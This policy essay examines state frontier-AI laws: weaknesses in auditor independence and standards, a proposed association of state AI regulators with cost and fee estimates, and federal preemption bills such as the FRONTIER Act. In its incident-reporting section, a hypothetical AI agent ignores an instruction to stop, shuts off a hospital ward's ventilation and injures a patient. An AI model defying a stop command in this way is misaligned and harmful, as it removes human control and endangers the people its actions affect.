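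A compliance audit can leave open the most important question, which is whether the company's framework sets adequate standards. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards only once a model succeeds in at least nine of ten simulated attacks on a hardened network, and the model succeeds in eight. The company has kept its promise without adding any safeguards, and the auditor can truthfully report substantial compliance. A reader at the state agency would need enough technical knowledge to object to the threshold.

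Illinois officials may not see much more than the public does. If they ask for access to the report, the developer can still redact it on the usual grounds. The law exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them, but it gives the state no clear right to demand either. Publication does let California, New York and every other state use the redacted reports without paying for an audit. New York could probably also use its rulemaking power to require developers to file them with its office.

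The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as insurers choose and pay the agencies that rate their private investments. Illinois prohibits the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. But a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. For individual members of the audit team, the law requires only that the report disclose their conflicts of interest, so someone who recently worked for the developer could apparently take part.

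Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that has a settled meaning in financial accounting but not yet in frontier AI safety. It also requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A firm with one such expert might qualify. The law does not create a licence for auditors or name anyone to write the standards. These gaps make auditor standards a promising subject for joint work.

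A common standard could specify the lead auditor's qualifications, the records an auditor must see before signing, and how long someone must wait after leaving a developer before auditing it. It could require auditors to repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, since reviewing documents alone would probably have missed the kind of vulnerabilities that Rein and Kaufman found. It could also require auditors to comment on whether thresholds are reasonable, though Illinois would have to change its law to include this in the compulsory audit.

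The other states could use the same standard to decide how much weight to give the Illinois reports, and could adopt it if they later require audits. The NAIC took nine months to go from designing its accreditation programme to adopting its first standards. If states began work in January 2027, they would have twelve months before the Illinois requirement takes effect.

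## An association of state AI regulators: members, money, powers and federal limits

Writing auditor standards for Illinois would be a natural first job for an association of state AI regulators. No such association exists, but several groups of state officials already work together on AI, and one might eventually take on that role.

### Groups that already work on AI

The attorneys general are probably furthest along. In November 2025, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah launched a bipartisan AI task force with the Attorney General Alliance, an association of state attorneys general. PYMNTS's *State AGs Form Bipartisan Task Force To Support Guardrails Around AI* (2025) lists the task force's three aims: identifying new problems with AI, developing safeguards that developers should follow, and keeping a standing forum where the offices can coordinate. OpenAI and Microsoft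 supported the task force. None of these aims involves testing a model or hiring people who could test one.

The National Association of Attorneys General covers the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the territories, much like the NAIC. It trains its members' staff and helps them share legal knowledge. Its most visible work on AI has been lobbying. Forty attorneys general signed its letter against a ten-year federal moratorium in May 2025, and 36 signed another letter that November.

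Privacy regulators have a smaller group, the Consortium of Privacy Regulators, which California's privacy agency and seven attorneys general formed in April 2025 to coordinate investigations under their states' privacy laws. Those laws already cover some uses of AI. Most of the twenty states with comprehensive privacy statutes let people opt out of high-risk automated decisions and make companies assess the risks.

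Legislators also cooperate across states. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) describes one group's campaign against the moratorium. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, reports that in 2026 the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws jointly asked AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. The companies would do this under an agreement that outsiders would verify. Legislators can pass the similar state laws that a shared reviewer would need, but they can't open investigations or lend out engineers.

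The Conference of State Bank Supervisors offers a second model besides the NAIC. It accredits state banking departments and runs a national licensing system for mortgage lenders and other non-bank financial companies. State regulators also examine some large payments companies jointly, so that a company faces one examination instead of dozens. Joint examinations would suit AI developers, which are few and operate nationwide. But payments companies cooperate partly because they need state licences, which AI developers do not need.

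### Proposals for a joint body

Few people seem to have published plans for an NAIC-style body for AI. The closest, Lenhart's *Do We Need a 'NIST for the States'?* (2025), proposes that states active in technology regulation build a new association, or expand an existing one, to work like the federal standards agency NIST. The association would do shared research, issue common frameworks for managing AI risk and represent the states in international standards bodies.

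Her main reason was that states increasingly cite international standards in their laws but have no diplomats to help write them. She also thought states would have some influence in negotiating those standards, because other governments had to work with the laws states had passed. She left open who would pay for the association, who would govern it, how it would align the states' laws and how consumers would take part.

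The body Lenhart proposes would resemble the part of the NAIC that writes handbooks more than the part that reviews pricing models. A common framework would help a small state ask better questions, but the state would still need someone to evaluate the answers.

The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "compact" to mean a division of roles between the federal government and the states, not an interstate compact.

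### Who the members would be

Every state has an insurance commissioner to represent it in the NAIC, but most have no official whose main job is regulating AI. An association of the agencies that administer frontier AI laws would have members from three states and would leave out the states that most need help. Other states may join later. CSIS lists frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, though Michigan's was not close to final approval in mid-2026.

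Attorneys general are the practical choice. Every state has one, they can use general consumer-protection law against a company that misleads people about its AI, and they bring the lawsuits under all three frontier laws. But an insurance department examines healthy companies on a schedule, whereas an attorney general usually starts with a suspected violation. A shared team that served only attorneys general would get most of its work after something had gone wrong. It would also have few people to advise in each state, since an attorney general may have only a handful of lawyers to face a technology company's large legal team, as Lenhart noted.

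Each state could choose a single voting member, normally the attorney general, and send technical staff from whichever agency has them. New York, for example, could send people from its new AI office. The association should not vote on what a state's law means, because California and New York would have good reason to leave if states without frontier AI laws could outvote them on their own statutes.

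### Few developers, no licences and no settled profession

The small number of developers is the best argument for pooling. If there are ten large frontier developers and every state reviews each one's safety framework separately, the states would do 500 reviews. A shared team would do ten, and its staff could get to know each company well.

It also creates problems that the NAIC doesn't have. The NAIC collects fees from thousands of insurers and can afford to lose any one of them, while an association with ten payers would lose a noticeable share of its income if one refused. Its reviewers would have fewer companies to compare. And because several leading developers are headquartered in California, much of the country would depend on California's regulator if states relied on the home state, as they do in insurance.

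The lack of a licensing requirement for AI developers is a more serious weakness. An insurer needs each state's permission to sell there, and the commissioner can withhold it. The pressure on states to be accredited also depends on licensing. No company needs a state's permission to train a model. New York and Illinois will require large developers to register, but registration gives the state only a list of companies, with no power to refuse one.

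States can also put pressure on developers through their own spending. An association could draft a purchasing clause under which state agencies buy only from developers that let the shared team see their unredacted audit reports. As a single customer, Wyoming has little influence over a developer, but thirty states with the same clause would have a lot. States could adopt the clause without agreeing on a new regulatory statute, though some would have to change their purchasing rules.

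The lack of a settled profession would hurt the association most at the start, when it was hiring. But it could at least hire people with backgrounds in network security, biology or auditing without fitting them into an existing system of exams.

### What a shared team would cost

If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including benefits, fifty states hiring three each would spend $45 million a year. A shared team of 30 would cost $9 million, or $180,000 a state, less than each state would spend to hire one specialist.

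That comparison leaves out a lot. AI companies compete for the same people and can pay far more than a state. The team would also need computing, secure offices for confidential material and somebody in each state to use its advice. The table adds these with invented but fairly modest figures:

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost | Per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 30 at $300,000 | $9.0 million | $180,000 |
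| Higher pay to compete with companies | Another $300,000 each | $9.0 million | $180,000 |
| Computing and outside help with tests | 40 evaluations at $50,000 | $2.0 million | $40,000 |
| Secure offices and systems | One site | $3.0 million | $60,000 |
| A contact in each state | 50 at $150,000 | $7.5 million | $150,000 |
| Total | | $30.5 million | $610,000 |

The total is more than three times the original $9 million. But separate offices would face the same pay competition, and 150 specialists at $600,000 each would cost $90 million, not including secure rooms. Finding 30 suitable people would be hard, and there may not be 150 who would work for state governments at any salary a legislature would approve.

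As with insurers' models, the saving shrinks when the question depends on local law, such as whether a landlord's screening software breaks Ohio law. A state concerned mostly with local uses of AI would get less from the team than the table suggests.

### Fees, dues and grants

The association would need $23 million a year, not counting the contacts, whom each state would employ itself. If ten developers shared that equally, each would pay $2.3 million, or 0.46% of the revenue above which the state laws treat a frontier developer as large. New York and Illinois might need to amend their laws before they could spend the money they collect from developers on a shared body.

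Fees based on revenue would be fairer to smaller companies but would make the team depend on a few large ones. If two developers earned 60% of the industry's revenue, they would together pay $13.8 million, and either could threaten the team's payroll by suing over the charge. Setting the fee by statute and having the states collect it would reduce that risk, as would a reserve equal to a year of spending. A statutory fee would also stop a developer from bargaining over the amount while the team was reviewing one of its models.

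Dues would make the association independent of the companies, but they are a poor way to raise this much. Even if all 50 states paid the NAIC's maximum of $150,000, dues would raise only $7.5 million, less than the basic payroll. Equal shares would be $460,000 per state. Setting shares by population would cut Wyoming's bill to roughly $40,000 and raise California's to about $2.7 million, enough for California to hire several specialists of its own.

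Grants could start the association quickly, but they run out, and a foundation that cares about AI may want a say in what the team investigates. Federal grants look especially unreliable now, because the administration has threatened to withhold money from states over their AI laws. The best mix is probably a grant or loan for the first two years, fees set by statute after that, and small dues so that members have some stake in the budget. Two years may not be enough, since the insurance product compact took far longer to support itself.

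### One incident report, from Buffalo to Wyoming

Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent running the ventilation in a Buffalo hospital ignores an instruction to stop, shuts off the air to a ward and injures a patient. The agent runs on a frontier developer's model. A hospital in Casper, Wyoming, uses the same product. The developer learns of the injury at 9 a.m. on a Monday, so it must report it to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday if the injury counts as a critical safety incident.

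| Step | What could stop it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reports to New York's AI office | The developer decides that the agent malfunctioned and that nobody lost control of the model | Guidance from New York on borderline cases |
| New York sends the report to the shared team | The law may not allow the office to give confidential reports to a private association | A statute that names the association, or a contract that makes its staff New York's consultants |
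| The team works out what happened | The report is only a short statement, and the team has no right to the agent's logs | A New York rule requiring more information after an incident |
| The team warns Wyoming | No office is responsible for AI, and Wyoming might have to release the report under its public-records law | A named contact, and a warning that leaves out the developer's secrets |
| Wyoming acts | The state has no frontier AI law to enforce against the developer | Consumer-protection law, or the state's powers over hospitals |

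The second step could easily stop the process. Permission to share a report with "appropriate state agencies", for example, might cover only New York's agencies, and a private non-profit is not a state agency. The NAIC handles this through contracts and confidentiality statutes that it has built up over decades. A new association would have to ask each member to check its law before the first incident, because members are unlikely to finish that work in the three days after one.

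The most useful information in this example is not very secret. The team could tell Wyoming that agents built on a certain model have ignored instructions to stop, and that hospitals should make sure staff can override the ventilation by hand. The Casper hospital would want to act on that warning, so Wyoming could prevent a second injury without any power over the developer.

Punishing the developer would be much harder. Wyoming's attorney general might have a case under consumer-protection law if the company had promised the hospital that staff could always stop the agent. Without such a promise, Wyoming would probably have to leave enforcement to New York, which may have little interest in what happened in Casper.

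### The December 2025 executive order

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome", Levy reported. In the same order, he told the Commerce Department to list problematic state rules and threatened to restrict broadband money and other grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

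The administration was slow to carry this out. The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January, but it was the only agency to meet the order's March deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). By late June the Commerce Department still had not published its list, and that delay held up a step the order required of the Federal Communications Commission. As of mid-June, Levy had found no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

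The order cannot repeal a state statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents acting alone, but federal agencies can sometimes override state law through regulation, only if Congress has given them the power.

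The order threatens an association's strongest members more than the association itself. It targets laws, so Wyoming could join and take advice without giving the Justice Department anything to challenge. But the advice would depend on reports that developers file under the New York, California and Illinois laws, and a successful lawsuit against one of those states could cut off information for every member.

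### What Congress has proposed

Congress has the clearest power to displace state AI laws, but it has struggled to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could not have required tests before a model's release, according to *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026), but they could still have regulated how people use AI.

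That line is hard to draw. A law on how a company offers a chatbot would probably survive, but a law that required the company to retrain the chatbot before offering it might not.

The sponsors rewrote the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a considerably different deal for the states:

| | June draft | July bill |
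|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Regulate AI model development specifically | Impose new duties on developers for frontier catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting |
| For how long | Three years | No end date in the summary |
| Role of state attorneys general | Seek injunctions | Opt in to receive reports and seek penalties |
| Outside checks on developers | A federally licensed verifier every six months | A yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the very largest developers |

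The summary leaves unclear whether the bill would override existing state laws. It says states could not impose "new" obligations, yet it names the three existing frontier laws as targets. The bill would clearly leave states their general laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchasing, so a joint purchasing clause might survive. A developer could still argue that a purchasing clause requiring safety audits was in effect a frontier rule.

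In several ways the July bill is stronger than the state laws it would displace. It would count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. It would also cover companies based on either spending or revenue. A developer with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would escape most of the duties in the state laws but would be a large developer under the bill. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, which no state can do under its frontier law.

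The bill would also change the Buffalo example. Wyoming's attorney general could opt in, receive incident reports without depending on New York, and sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. A state that had never passed an AI law would have both information and the authority to act on it, but it would still have no one able to understand the reports. A shared team could interpret them if the federal rules let attorneys general show them to the team.

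### For and against federal control

*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) made a constitutional case to a House subcommittee for leaving the regulation of frontier AI development to the federal government. Frazier's practical argument starts from a Supreme Court case about California's rules on pork. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standards without changing what a pig is, but a developer cannot afford a separate training run for each of the 50 states, so one state's rules on training would change the model that everyone gets. This would burden people in other states, who had no vote for the legislators responsible. Frazier would let states regulate how AI is used, act against deception, and set purchasing standards.

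His argument is strong against a state law that dictates how to train a model, but weaker against the three frontier laws, which mainly require companies to publish their safety plans, follow them and report accidents. A developer can comply with all three using the same model. An association would also partly answer his complaint about consent, because it would give Wyoming a say in common standards. But Wyoming would still have no vote on California's statutes, which would continue to set the terms for developers.

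Supporters of a federal law also want uniform rules. In a release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the July bill's "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" as an alternative to 50 different sets of rules. Privacy Daily reported that Senator Mike Rounds had called such a "hodgepodge" a "bad outcome" when he backed the idea of the 2025 moratorium. An association could make state laws more alike but could not guarantee uniformity. Only about half the states have adopted the NAIC's AI bulletin, even though adopting it required no legislation.

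State officials mostly answer that Congress would be taking away working laws before showing it could replace them. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), state lawmakers warned that the June draft would "tie the hands of lawmakers at a moment of rapid technological transformation". The 36 attorneys general made a similar point about speed in November 2025. The NAIC, which has its own jurisdiction to protect, wrote to congressional leaders to restate its "strong opposition" to a broad moratorium.

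Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, objected that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under a ceiling, a state that spots a new danger can no longer add its own requirement and has to persuade Congress to act.

The history of these bills partly supports both camps. The federal proposals borrow most of their structure from the state laws, so the states' experiments were useful, and CSIS argues that Congress should learn from them instead of treating them as an obstacle. In July, Chris Lehane of OpenAI called this process "reverse federalism", in which states settle on a common baseline while Washington builds towards a national standard. But the federal bill also fixes gaps that all three states left, and those states had largely copied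 one another's definitions.

Narrowing the preemption won over some critics. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, its preemption would make it do more harm than good. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed that draft and now supports the July bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objects that the bill would still displace state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

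For a state with no specialists, the July bill would probably improve on the present system, as long as the federal office did its job. But Congress could displace the state laws and then fail to fund the office, or a later administration could lose interest in it. A safer version would restore the states' powers if the federal office missed its deadlines or stopped licensing verifiers.

### The new Congress

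The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

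Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. The new majority may want tougher duties for developers and less preemption. The White House has been asking Congress to preempt state AI rules since March 2026, and the president can veto a bill that does not. A compromise would therefore probably displace at least some state laws on frontier AI, perhaps in exchange for federal duties that the industry would not otherwise accept.

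State officials who want an association don't have to wait for the outcome, but they should choose its first projects carefully. Drafting a model law on frontier AI would be the riskiest, since Congress might override it before many states had passed it. A small team that reads safety reports for attorneys general would be useful under current state laws and even more useful under the July bill. The team could also help states buy AI systems and investigate harmful uses of them, work that both House proposals would leave largely to the states.
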